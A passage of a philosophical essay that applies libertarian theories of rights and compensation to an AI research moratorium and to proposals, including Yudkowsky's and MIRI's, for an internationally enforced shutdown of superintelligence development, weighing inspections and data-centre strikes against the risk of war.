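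Feinberg extends the argument to killing, using another of Thomson's cases. An attacker drives a tank at you with a child tied to the front, and you can survive only by blowing it up. If you do, you owe the attacker's heirs nothing, but you are strongly obliged to make amends to the child's parents. Officials who stop a reckless developer in defence of others likewise owe him nothing, but if they seal chips that pose no threat, they owe the owner something, however good their reasons.

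In *Specifying Absolute Rights*, Shafer-Landau says he thinks the owner's right never covered emergencies. He accepts that the hiker very likely owes compensation but denies that this proves an infringement. A motorist who fills his tank owes the petrol station money without having infringed anyone's rights. If you run across my lawn to save a child drowning next door, you owe me nothing, even if you infringed my right. The hiker's debt might come from some other principle, perhaps that society would suffer if people could take things without permission or payment.

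These examples are less damaging than they look. The motorist owes money because he is buying petrol, whereas the hiker has no agreement with the cabin owner. You owe me nothing for crossing my lawn because I lost nothing, but you would owe me for my roses if you had trampled them. Still, Shafer-Landau is right that the debt could come from something other than an infringed right. If officials close someone's laboratory, the source of the debt affects how secure her claim to compensation is. If her right survives the emergency, the state owes her the money because it infringed that right. If her right lapses, she needs some further principle to support her claim, and a legislature that rejects the principle may pay her nothing.

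### Full compensation, market price and Nozick's principle

People who agree that officials must pay can still disagree about how much. Full compensation, in Nozick's sense, covers the person's whole loss. If closing your shop for a week costs you $1,000 and doesn't bother you in any other way, $1,000 compensates you fully.

A market price is usually higher than full compensation, because a seller can demand a share of the buyer's gain. If the closure is worth $5,000 to me and I need your agreement, you might hold out for $3,000. Nozick objects to letting people cross boundaries whenever they pay full compensation, partly because the person who crosses then keeps all the benefit of the exchange.

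Under Nozick's *principle of compensation*, people who forbid a risky activity must compensate those whom the prohibition disadvantages, but only for being left worse off than others normally are, not for all their losses. Nozick's manufacturer therefore gets nothing for his lost profits. But an epileptic who may not drive loses something that most adults rely on, so the people who forbid him to drive must make up for it, perhaps by paying for taxis. Nozick admits that he can't state the principle exactly and isn't completely comfortable using it.

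Thomson also thinks we may owe less than the full cost, but her reason is fairness. All of us, including you, should share the burden of saving the child. If the box and the drug cost $300 and two of us broke in, each of the three should bear $100, so we would pay you $200. She prefers not to call this compensation, because its purpose is to make your loss no greater than ours.

### Can payment make coercion permissible?

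Nozick uses compensation to explain why a protection agency may impose its ban. In *Whither anarchy?*, Barnett (1977) objects that this confuses compensation with a purchase price. A buyer's payment makes an exchange permissible because the seller accepts it, whereas compensation is what a wrongdoer owes his victim afterwards. A man who takes your car and leaves a cheque for its full value, for example, has still stolen it. Barnett writes, in a passage that Warren quotes, that compensation "does not make an aggression permissible or justified".

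According to Warren, Eric Mack thinks Barnett begs the question, because Nozick's point is that an agency that follows the principle violates no rights. Mack also distinguishes rights as boundaries, which nobody may cross without your consent, from rights as liabilities, which others may cross if they compensate you. He observes that Nozick starts by treating rights as boundaries but treats them as liabilities when he turns to risk. He suggests we could instead read Nozick as starting with rights as liabilities and arguing that they are boundaries in most situations.

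Mack's reading makes Nozick more consistent, but it doesn't explain why payment should be enough in cases of risk. Without an explanation, payment could excuse a great deal. Warren mentions that Hillel Steiner has used compensation to reconcile conscription with self-ownership. A government might use a similar argument to justify forcing engineers to do safety research, provided it paid them well.

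A catastrophe exception avoids Barnett's objection. The hiker may break into the cabin because he will otherwise freeze, not because he intends to pay. If he broke in on a sunny day to eat his lunch, leaving money on the table wouldn't make it permissible. Similarly, only the danger, not the officials' ability to pay, can justify closing a laboratory. Once the danger has justified the closure, they owe the payment.

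Barnett also accuses Nozick of assuming a "just price" for crossing a boundary. Prices normally come from agreements, but when officials cross a person's boundary, that person has agreed to nothing. An engineer may say that losing two years of research costs her $5 million, but there is no sale price against which to judge whether she is exaggerating.

This is a serious problem for Nozick, because an agency that pays too little violates the rights of the people it restrains. It is less serious for a catastrophe exception, since a government that underpays still owes the difference but was right to act. Barnett himself accepts that people who violate rights must restore what they took as far as humanly possible, even though money can't equal a lost limb. Courts estimate such losses whenever they award damages for an injury.

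Roy Childs raised a simpler objection, which concerns the form of compensation. Nozick's agency compensates people with its own protection services, so it offers them, in Childs's words, "nothing less than the State". An AI developer might object similarly if the government closed his laboratory and compensated him with free safety inspections.

### Must the rescuer also face punishment?

In *Rejoinder to Borer on the NAP*, Block says you may shoot a Coke machine to save the world if you are willing to compensate its owner. He also says that when you break a man's rib by pushing him out of the path of a truck, you must pay him if he insists. For graver infringements, Block wants punishment as well as compensation.

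*Libertarian easements revisited* (Dominiak 2021) argues that it is enough to pay the owner whose land is crossed. An easement is a right to use someone else's land for a limited purpose, such as reaching your own. Suppose an investor owns a ring of land, and nobody can reach the middle without crossing it. If the middle is unowned, Block lets people cross the ring to claim it, because otherwise the investor would control land he has never worked. Dominiak gives the same permission to someone who already owns the middle, because otherwise her right to enter her land would conflict with the investor's right to keep her off his. The investor may not stop or punish her for crossing, but she must compensate him.

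Dominiak considers a captain who can save his ship and crew from a storm only by throwing a customer's cargo overboard. Dominiak thinks the captain ought to do it and must compensate the customer, but deserves no punishment, because nobody deserves blame for doing what he ought to do. Dominiak says the same about a father who steals bread for his starving child. Block sympathises with the father but thinks he committed a crime and should be punished.

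Dominiak's rule suits a catastrophe exception better than Block's does. If officials ought to close a laboratory, it makes little sense to jail them for closing it. Rothbard would let the owner resist them by force, but Dominiak's rule only lets him claim compensation from them.

But the example of the bread should worry libertarians. Block objects that if people may trespass to save their lives, governments may run welfare programmes for people who would otherwise starve. Dominiak replies that his captain must choose between infringing one person's rights and infringing another's, whereas welfare meets needs, which create no rights under libertarianism. Yet he admits that the child has no right to the bread either, and defends the father on the grounds that a death is a much greater evil than a petty theft. A libertarian who wants an exception only for catastrophes can accept what Dominiak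 says about payment without accepting such a low threshold for infringing rights.

### A two-year moratorium

Suppose a government halts advanced AI research for two years and seals chips whose use it can't monitor. The following figures are illustrative:

- A *reckless developer*, who was about to start a dangerous system, loses $2 billion in profit.
- A *careful developer*, whose research endangers nobody yet but might lead to a dangerous system, loses $500 million in profit.
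- A *chip owner*, who rents his chips to film studios, loses $1 million in rent.
- An *engineer* who earned $300,000 a year has no work for six months and then takes a different job at $200,000 a year. Over the two years she loses $300,000.

If 20 careful developers, 10,000 chip owners and 100,000 engineers each lose these amounts, their losses total $50 billion, or $500 for each of 100 million taxpayers.

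The reckless developer gets nothing, because officials stop him in defence of others. Someone who doubts, as Warren does, that dangerous experiments count as aggression might have to award him the full $2 billion. The table shows what the other parties would receive.

| Rule | Careful developer | Chip owner | Engineer | Who pays? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compensation | $500 million | $1 million | $300,000 | The government |
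| Nozick's principle | Nothing | $1 million | $25,000 | The government |
| Thomson's fair shares, if equal | $500 million less $500 | $999,500 | $299,500 | Everyone, at $500 each |
| Block's rule | $500 million | $1 million | $300,000 | The officials themselves, who may also face punishment |

Under Nozick's principle, the careful developer is in the same position as the manufacturer and gets nothing for lost profits. The engineer gets six months of ordinary pay, assumed in the table to be $25,000, because she is worse off than people normally are only while she has no job. The chip owner wasn't doing anything risky, so he receives full compensation. The total is $12.5 billion, a quarter of what full compensation for everyone would cost.

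Thomson's rule gives nearly the same results as full compensation here, because so many people share the burden. The results change if people contribute in proportion to their wealth, which she also considers. If the country's total wealth is $50 trillion, everyone loses 0.1 percent of their wealth. A careful developer worth $100 billion would then bear $100 million of its own loss and receive $400 million in compensation.

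The table leaves out market prices because the owners could set them almost as high as they liked. If the government needed every chip owner's agreement, the last owner to agree could demand $1 billion for a $1 million loss.

Full compensation also has an odd result when the danger is extinction. It leaves people no worse off than they would have been without the moratorium, but without the moratorium they might have died. Suppose the moratorium lowers the engineer's risk of death by one percentage point, and she values her life at $10 million. The reduction is worth $100,000 to her, so the government might subtract that amount and claim that it owes her only $200,000.

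Dominiak faces a similar problem with the cargo, which would have sunk anyway if the captain had kept it on board. He replies that libertarians can hold the captain strictly liable and so make him pay for any damage he causes, whatever would have happened otherwise. The engineer can also appeal to fairness, since everyone else gets a safer world too and the government doesn't charge them $100,000 for it. Nozick would support her, because he denied that people may confer a benefit on you and then demand payment.

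Some people lose money without having a claim under any of these rules. A café next to the careful developer's office may go out of business, but its owner never had a right to the engineers' custom. Other people can't be compensated, such as a patient who dies because the moratorium delayed a treatment. Johnson thinks that people who permissibly infringe a constraint should feel tragic remorse and often owe reparations, so officials might at least owe something to the patient's family.

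### Who should pay?

It seems fair that the hiker pays, since he breaks into the cabin to save himself, but officials who impose a moratorium act for everyone. *Rights Infringement, Compensation, and Luck Egalitarianism* (Spafford 2025) challenges the common view that whoever infringes a right has a special duty to compensate the victim. In one case, a computer glitch sends someone an email from your account permitting him to do something. He does it in good faith, and you suffer a large loss. Spafford thinks it would be as unfair to make the recipient bear the whole loss as to make you bear it, so the two of you should split it, though the recipient also owes you an apology.

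Officials aren't in quite this position, because they know that the chip owner objects. But their position may be similar if they have good evidence of danger when they impose the moratorium and the danger turns out to have been imaginary. *Responsibility and compensation rights* raises the related question of whether people who pose no risk can claim full compensation when the person who infringed their rights wasn't responsible for the harm, for instance because he couldn't have foreseen it.

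Spafford also points out that the benefits of an infringement often go to someone other than the infringer, which gives us a reason to ask the beneficiaries to pay. Maritime law has long done this in cases like the captain's, by dividing the loss among the owners of the ship and all the cargo, including the cargo that survives. If all 8 billion people who benefit from the moratorium shared its cost equally, each would owe $6.25. But no government can tax the whole world, so the taxpayers of the country that acts would have to pay $500 each.

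Most libertarians think this tax infringes rights too. If the government owed every taxpayer full compensation for his $500, it would have to return the money and would have nothing left for the engineer. Payments can only determine who bears the $50 billion loss. Block says in the *Rejoinder* that governments steal their funds from taxpayers, so he would regard compensation from the treasury as paying one victim with another's money.

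A catastrophe exception doesn't obviously cover the tax either. The moratorium would reduce the danger just as much if the government paid the engineers nothing, so the tax isn't necessary to avert the catastrophe. The best reply is to treat the moratorium and the payments as a single measure. Officials have to choose the least serious infringement that will suffice. Taking $500 from each taxpayer seems less serious than leaving 100,000 engineers with losses of $300,000, which could cost some of them their homes. If so, a moratorium with compensation is a less serious infringement than one without it.

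Thomson offers another argument for the tax. She imagines a state with eleven citizens, one of whom will die without a drug. Eight of the others could supply it only by nearly exhausting their own stocks, while the remaining two have plenty but refuse to help. She thinks the state may make the two contribute because it would be unfair to leave the whole burden to the eight. But she finds it hard to explain why the eight may take from the two if they could meet the need themselves. A libertarian could therefore insist that the government ask for donations first and tax people only to cover any shortfall.

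Warren reports that Mack thinks Nozick's own principles permit a slightly larger state than the minimal one, a state that may tax but do no more. Warren finds Mack's limit at least as hard to defend as Nozick's.

The government could reduce the tax by first collecting from people who helped create the emergency. In Feinberg's tank case, if the attacker survives, he surely owes the child's parents more than you do. If reckless developers made the moratorium necessary and have $10 billion between them, collecting it would reduce the tax from $500 to $400. And if developers owe the public for the risks they impose, as supporters of apocalypse insurance believe, the government could subtract that debt from the careful developer's award.

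### Would a duty to pay prevent false emergencies?

A government that must pay $50 billion to impose a moratorium has more reason to check whether it is necessary than one that can impose it for free. It also has a reason to choose milder measures. If it could achieve the same safety by sealing the chips of 1,000 owners instead of 10,000, it would save $9 billion.

But the officials who declare an emergency pay compensation with other people's money. Frightened voters may not mind an extra $500 in tax, or a government can borrow the money and leave its successors to repay it. Some companies might even welcome a false emergency, since a developer whose project was failing could receive $500 million for profits it would never have made.

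Warren notices a similar weakness in Nozick's account. If the protection agency offers cheap services to people who haven't joined, it gives them a reason not to join at full price. Likewise, people might buy chips just so the government will pay to seal them. To prevent this, the government could pay only for investments made before it announced the moratorium, and let an independent court value the losses.

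Block's rule would restrain officials too much. If 500 legislators voted for the moratorium, each would personally owe $100 million. Few could pay this, so most would vote against a moratorium even if it were necessary to save humanity.

Dominiak's distinction between justified infringements and crimes suggests a better rule. If the emergency was real, or officials had good evidence that it was, the state pays compensation and nobody goes to prison. If officials invented the danger, they violated people's rights without justification, so a court may punish them and make them contribute to the compensation. This would deter officials from lying without deterring them from acting on good evidence.

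The government shouldn't have to pay before it acts. A hiker with no money may still take shelter in the cabin, and a poor country may still close a dangerous laboratory. But a debt that falls due only years later will hardly restrain the officials who incur it. The law could instead require monthly payments, about $2 billion each in this example, which would give officials a reason to check every month whether the danger had passed.

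## Would an exception cover the 2023 call for an enforced AI shutdown?

A moratorium in one country may move the research abroad, even if the government compensates people at home fairly. Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known proposal for preventing this in his TIME article *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, which appeared on 29 March 2023. He founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI. An open letter had just asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Yudkowsky didn't sign it because he thought it asked for too little.

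### What Yudkowsky proposed

Yudkowsky expects that if anyone builds superhuman AI under present conditions, everyone on Earth will die. He called for:

- an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces
- the closure of all large clusters of the chips that train AI
- a limit on the computing power anyone may use for training, which would fall as training methods improved
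- a record of every such chip sold
- force against outsiders, so that if a country that hadn't joined the agreement built a cluster, the allies would "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike"

Yudkowsky also wanted nuclear powers to say openly that they would accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* objected that he was asking readers to fear a hypothetical danger more than a likely war. In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, a study for the free-market R Street Institute, Thierer (2023) wrote that Yudkowsky wanted governments to consider airstrikes, "potentially even with nuclear weapons".

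Two days after the article appeared, Yudkowsky denied having proposed a nuclear strike. He said he had meant that the allies should be willing to destroy a country's data centre even at the risk that that country would retaliate with nuclear weapons. He endorses the taboo against using nuclear weapons first. The article supports his account, since it mentions airstrikes and a risk of nuclear war but not a nuclear strike.

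He also insisted that he was calling for law and treaty, not private violence. In his 2026 essay *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he argues that a well-run state uses force in ways people can predict and avoid. For example, people know that nobody will shoot them if they pay their taxes. Private attacks are not predictable in this way, and he thinks they would also fail.

Predictability is an advantage, but as Yudkowsky admits, it doesn't make force just. And only people who are able to comply can avoid the force. A government can avoid an airstrike by closing its data centre, but a cleaner who works there can't close it and may not know what the machines are for.

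### Why someone with libertarian sympathies might turn to states

Yudkowsky starts from a rule many libertarians would accept. If a product endangers only customers who understand the danger, the matter is between them and the company. If it endangers people nearby, as cigarette smoke does, each city or country can make its own rules. Superhuman AI could kill people on the other side of the planet, so he thinks it requires a treaty.

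Nate Soares, who proposed apocalypse insurance, is more reluctant to rely on states. He would prefer a boycott of AI companies that refused to pay for the insurance, but he doubts people could organise one. He spent years on technical research partly because he didn't expect governments to solve the problem either, but the research made little progress. As a last resort, he now supports a state-enforced shutdown, because states already exist and have at least managed to cooperate over nuclear weapons.

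This explains why a libertarian might choose states to enforce a shutdown, but not what those states have a right to do. If Nozick is right that people gain no new rights by joining together, an alliance of governments has no more right to destroy a data centre than their individual citizens do.

Soares's boycott would infringe no one's rights, since it only involves refusing to trade. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) notes that NVIDIA designs most AI chips, and that TSMC makes them on machines that only ASML builds. If ASML alone refused to supply anyone who made chips for dangerous projects, it could do much of what a ban is meant to do. Its refusal wouldn't affect chips that people already own. ASML would probably also lose a lot of money, but governments could offer to cover its losses before they threatened anyone with force.

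### From the article to a draft agreement

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) turned the idea of a worldwide moratorium into a draft treaty. Yudkowsky and Soares argued for a shutdown in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, the book proposes that nobody be allowed to own more than eight of the most advanced chips without oversight, and that a coalition destroy rogue data centres through "cyberattacks or sabotage or conventional airstrikes".

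MIRI published a full proposal in November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead the coalition, and its members would accept these terms:

- *Training*: Nobody may use more than 10²⁴ operations to train a system. Runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need approval and monitoring.
- *Chips*: Any cluster more powerful than 16 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must move to a monitored facility.
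- *Research*: Members ban research that would bring superintelligence closer or make violations harder to detect. They may not fund, teach or publish it.
- *Enforcement*: Members first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If these fail, or in an emergency, they may use "Protective Actions", which include sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes. They may use them against members and non-members alike.

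Calls for a halt continued in 2026 with Sanders and Casar's bill. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour reject a ban on new American data centres because people could still build dangerous AI. Their group, ControlAI, wants governments to prohibit superintelligence itself.

### The ban at home

Whether a domestic ban would work depends mostly on other countries. MIRI's agreement estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but nobody enforced the ban elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years. Yudkowsky argues that stopping 5 percent of AI research wouldn't save 5 percent of the people, because everyone would still die, only slightly later.

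Thierer considers bans largely futile because many countries would never give up AI while their adversaries were developing it. If he is right, a national ban would put engineers out of work to gain a six-month delay. But a legislature could pass a ban that takes effect only when the other leading countries have adopted one too. Such a ban would infringe nobody's rights until it had a reasonable chance of working.

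Even a worldwide halt might not help if researchers couldn't use the time. *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* argues that research on making AI safe is almost inseparable from research on making it more capable, so a halt would hold back both. MIRI's agreement partly addresses this objection by letting its technical body authorise some training runs for safety research, but researchers might not learn enough from small systems to control much larger ones.

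An exception permits only the least serious infringement that will suffice. Yudkowsky wanted to close every large cluster, whereas MIRI's later proposed agreement would keep them open under supervision and let people go on using existing systems. If supervision is enough, closing the clusters would infringe their owners' rights more than necessary, and the exception would not cover it.

The training limit is still very strict. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about four times as many operations as the agreement would permit. MIRI defends the low limit by arguing that nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous. This is a reasonable argument for a temporary limit while inspectors test systems trained below it, as the agreement allows. It would be a poor reason to keep the limit if the tests kept showing that slightly larger systems were safe too.

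The agreement is meant to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, but it also suggests that world leaders may want to solve problems such as unemployment before they lift the restrictions. Unemployment is a serious harm, but it isn't the catastrophe that justified the ban, so it can't justify prolonging the ban. The agreement also isn't easy to leave, because a country must give 12 months' notice, during which the others may make sure it can't pursue superintelligence.

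Reason calls the book's plan "astoundingly casual authoritarianism" that would put the world on a permanent wartime footing. Members already plan to review MIRI's agreement every three years. The agreement would be less open to this charge if it expired at each review unless members voted to renew it.

### Inspections

Inspectors would work inside monitored data centres, interview researchers and track where they are employed. If they suspected a hidden site, its government would have to admit them within 24 hours. An inspection still infringes the rights of a chip owner who objects, because a government's signature doesn't count as its citizens' consent.

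Monitoring places a moderate burden on each person, so the number of lives it must save depends largely on how many people officials watch. On the scale used earlier, a measure must save one life in expectation for every 10 points of infringement. MIRI estimates that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. If monitoring infringes each person's rights by 100 points, watching them would have to save 50,000 lives. Watching the 70,000 or so people who attend the main AI conferences would have to save 700,000. Watching the roughly one million employees of the main hardware companies would have to save 10 million, which means lowering the chance of extinction by one in 800. A ban that worked could plausibly meet all three requirements.

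Haldar, in *AI doomers will doom us*, expects monitoring to go much further because people could also train dangerous AI on ordinary processors. He argues that officials would end up policing all computation, forbidding encryption and watching for unusual uses of electricity. This could happen on MIRI's own figures. The number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of three each year. If this continued for four years, a fifth of an H100, which is about as powerful as a home computer, could do what had taken a cluster of 16 H100s at the start.

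MIRI proposes banning research that makes AI training more efficient. The ban would restrict teaching and publishing, which harm nobody until someone else misuses the results, but it might spare billions of people from surveillance. It would have to be very effective, because if it only doubled the time it takes for efficiency to triple, home computers would become dangerous after eight years instead of four.

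Inspectors may also find it hard to tell what a cluster is doing. Scher, who helped write the agreement, acknowledges in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025) that harmless AI activities are difficult to distinguish from dangerous ones. If inspectors can't reliably tell the two apart, they will either miss violations or close facilities that endanger nobody.

### Force against a country that never signed

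Yudkowsky grants that most international agreements bind only the countries that sign them, and that a threat to strike other countries would be extraordinary. Whether a country has signed matters less to a libertarian than to a diplomat. On a libertarian view, someone who is about to kill you is liable to defensive force even in another country, and harmless people don't become liable because of a refusal to sign. To judge whether a strike would be justified, we therefore need to know what is happening inside the data centre.

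Under Nozick's test, the allies could act in self-defence if the operators were about to start a system that nobody could control, but usually not while a cluster was half-built. Yudkowsky's article would have allowed them to strike while it was half-built. MIRI's agreement is stricter, since it requires credible evidence that someone is trying to develop superintelligence or is about to.

But *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book, weakens this safeguard. Under its definitions, anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". This rule would cover a hospital that trained an oversized system to read X-rays. Such a presumption might be enough to justify a fine, but it is far too weak to justify bombing.

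Even if the operators are liable to defensive force, the guards, cleaners and people next door aren't, so killing them requires an exception. At the earlier threshold of 1,000 lives saved for each innocent person killed, a strike that killed 50 such people would have to save 50,000 lives in expectation. Under MIRI's agreement, members must minimise harm to civilians only "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". An exception would be stricter, requiring the allies to warn the staff an hour before the strike, for example, if they could still destroy the building.

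Supporters of strikes cite Israel's 1981 destruction of an unfinished Iraqi reactor as a precedent. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of Yudkowsky's article, one commenter added Israel's 2007 strike on a suspected nuclear site in Syria. Neither strike led to a wider war, but another commenter replied that in both cases a nuclear power had attacked a country without nuclear weapons. The precedents therefore provide little evidence about Yudkowsky's own example, North Korea, which he says has about 50 nuclear bombs. He doubts that it would retaliate, since it would expect to be destroyed if it did.

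Yudkowsky also thinks that clear warnings would make strikes less likely, because wars often begin when one country misjudges what another will do. This is a good reason to announce a policy of enforcement in advance. But a threat deters only if the allies are prepared to carry it out, so they still have to ask whether strikes would be permissible.

### When enforcement creates a second danger

Suppose a nuclear-armed country outside the agreement builds a data centre. The allies can destroy it, but the strike may start a nuclear war that kills one billion people. The table compares the number of people the strike would save with the number the war would kill. All figures are illustrative.

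| Chance that the data centre leads to extinction | Share of this risk that the strike removes | Chance that the strike starts a war | Expected lives saved | Expected deaths in war | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 percent | Half | 5 percent | 3.96 billion | 50 million | +3.91 billion |
| 10 percent | Half | 5 percent | 400 million | 50 million | +350 million |
| 1 percent | Half | 5 percent | 40 million | 50 million | −10 million |
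| 10 percent | One twentieth | 5 percent | 40 million | 50 million | −10 million |
| 10 percent | Half | 50 percent | 400 million | 500 million | −100 million |

For every percentage point that the strike adds to the chance of war, it must remove more than an eighth of a point from the chance of extinction. A commenter on the forum LessWrong thought that nearly everyone would call Yudkowsky's proposals deranged if the risk were about 1 percent, and would support them if it were 50 percent or more. The results in the table are consistent with both judgments, but they don't depend on the risk of extinction alone. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum who put the risk below 20 percent called the plan "absolutely insane". He was thinking of repeated attacks on China, which would resemble the last row. MIRI's agreement avoids that case as long as China remains a member.

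Reason would presumably put the risk well below 1 percent. The magazine's review argues that AI systems that can predict the world can't necessarily steer it, and that markets and societies would constrain even a very intelligent machine. It also says that language models can't act in the world, which is hard to maintain after the incident in AISI's hacking exercise. But that incident falls far short of showing that a particular data centre has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone.

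It is easier to judge how much of the risk a strike would remove. If dozens of other data centres are doing the same work, destroying one removes almost none of the risk, as in the fourth row. Yudkowsky says he meant force to be used to protect a ban that was already working. His argument therefore doesn't support strikes while most countries still allow large training runs.

The table subtracts the war's deaths as if an earthquake had caused them. But the allies would have provoked the country that did the killing, and Nozick denies that another person's decision automatically relieves you of responsibility. If we counted the war's victims as people the allies had killed, the threshold would require saving 1,000 lives for each of them. A strike with 50 million expected deaths would then have to save 50 billion lives, more than six times the world's population. That seems too strict, because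 the retaliating government would bear much of the blame. Still, a strike should save many more lives than the war would take.

When the balance is negative, the exception supports stopping the allies. Suppose a neutral country could intercept their missiles. This would infringe the allies' property rights, but in the third row it would save 10 million lives in expectation, so the neutral country could appeal to the same exception. If the allies believe the second row is correct and the neutral country believes the third is, each will think it is permitted to use force against the other. Disagreement about the estimates would itself make war more likely.

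Thierer raises this kind of problem when he asks whether efforts to control AI could create even bigger existential risks. In *New Report* (2023), a summary of his study, he recalls Bertrand Russell's 1951 prediction that human life would probably end within the century unless a single government controlled all the major weapons. Russell was wrong, and Thierer is glad that nobody followed Russell's advice.

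Yudkowsky uses the same history to argue that a ban wouldn't require tyranny, because countries slowed the spread of nuclear weapons without a world government. Both are right to doubt that only a world government could have prevented a nuclear war. But the nuclear precedent is less encouraging for a ban on superintelligence. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired nuclear weapons anyway, and humanity survived, but if Yudkowsky is right, everyone would die if even one group evaded the ban and built superintelligence.

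The allies would therefore need a trustworthy judge of the evidence before they acted. Under MIRI's agreement, the Executive Council reviews each strike, but it initially consists of the United States and China and decides by unanimity. Either country could apparently veto a finding against itself over a strike it had ordered. The treaty that accompanies the book is better on this point, because its council has 15 members and decides most questions by majority. Neither draft requires the council to approve a strike in advance, but both should whenever there is time.

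### What would each theory permit?

| Position | Ban and inspections | Strike that kills bystanders | Strike on an empty building that may provoke a war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolutist | Only against aggressors | Forbidden | Permitted if the operators are aggressors |
| Minimiser | Permitted if they prevent more violations than they involve | Permitted on the same condition | Permitted on the same condition, counting the war's victims |
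| Threshold theorist | Permitted if other countries also comply | Permitted if it saves enough lives after subtracting deaths in war | Permitted if the balance is large enough |

It is odd that the absolutist forbids the allies to kill one guard to save humanity but seems to allow them to bomb an empty building even if another government will respond by killing a billion people. He could avoid this by holding the allies responsible for foreseeable retaliation. But he would then have to say how likely retaliation must be before they are responsible for it, which is the kind of question about risk that absolute rights were supposed to avoid.

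For the minimiser, the result depends on whether extinction would violate anyone's rights. If the operators are reckless, he can count eight billion violations and use the table of illustrative figures unchanged. If nobody would be at fault, he gives no weight to the expected lives saved, but the war would still involve up to a billion violations, so he must oppose the strike even in the first row.

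The threshold theorist can support inspections of large clusters and a ban that takes effect once other leading countries adopt it. She can't support an airstrike on a data centre today, because no worldwide ban exists for it to protect. If one did, she would still need good evidence about that data centre, the chance that its owners would rebuild it, and the chance of war.
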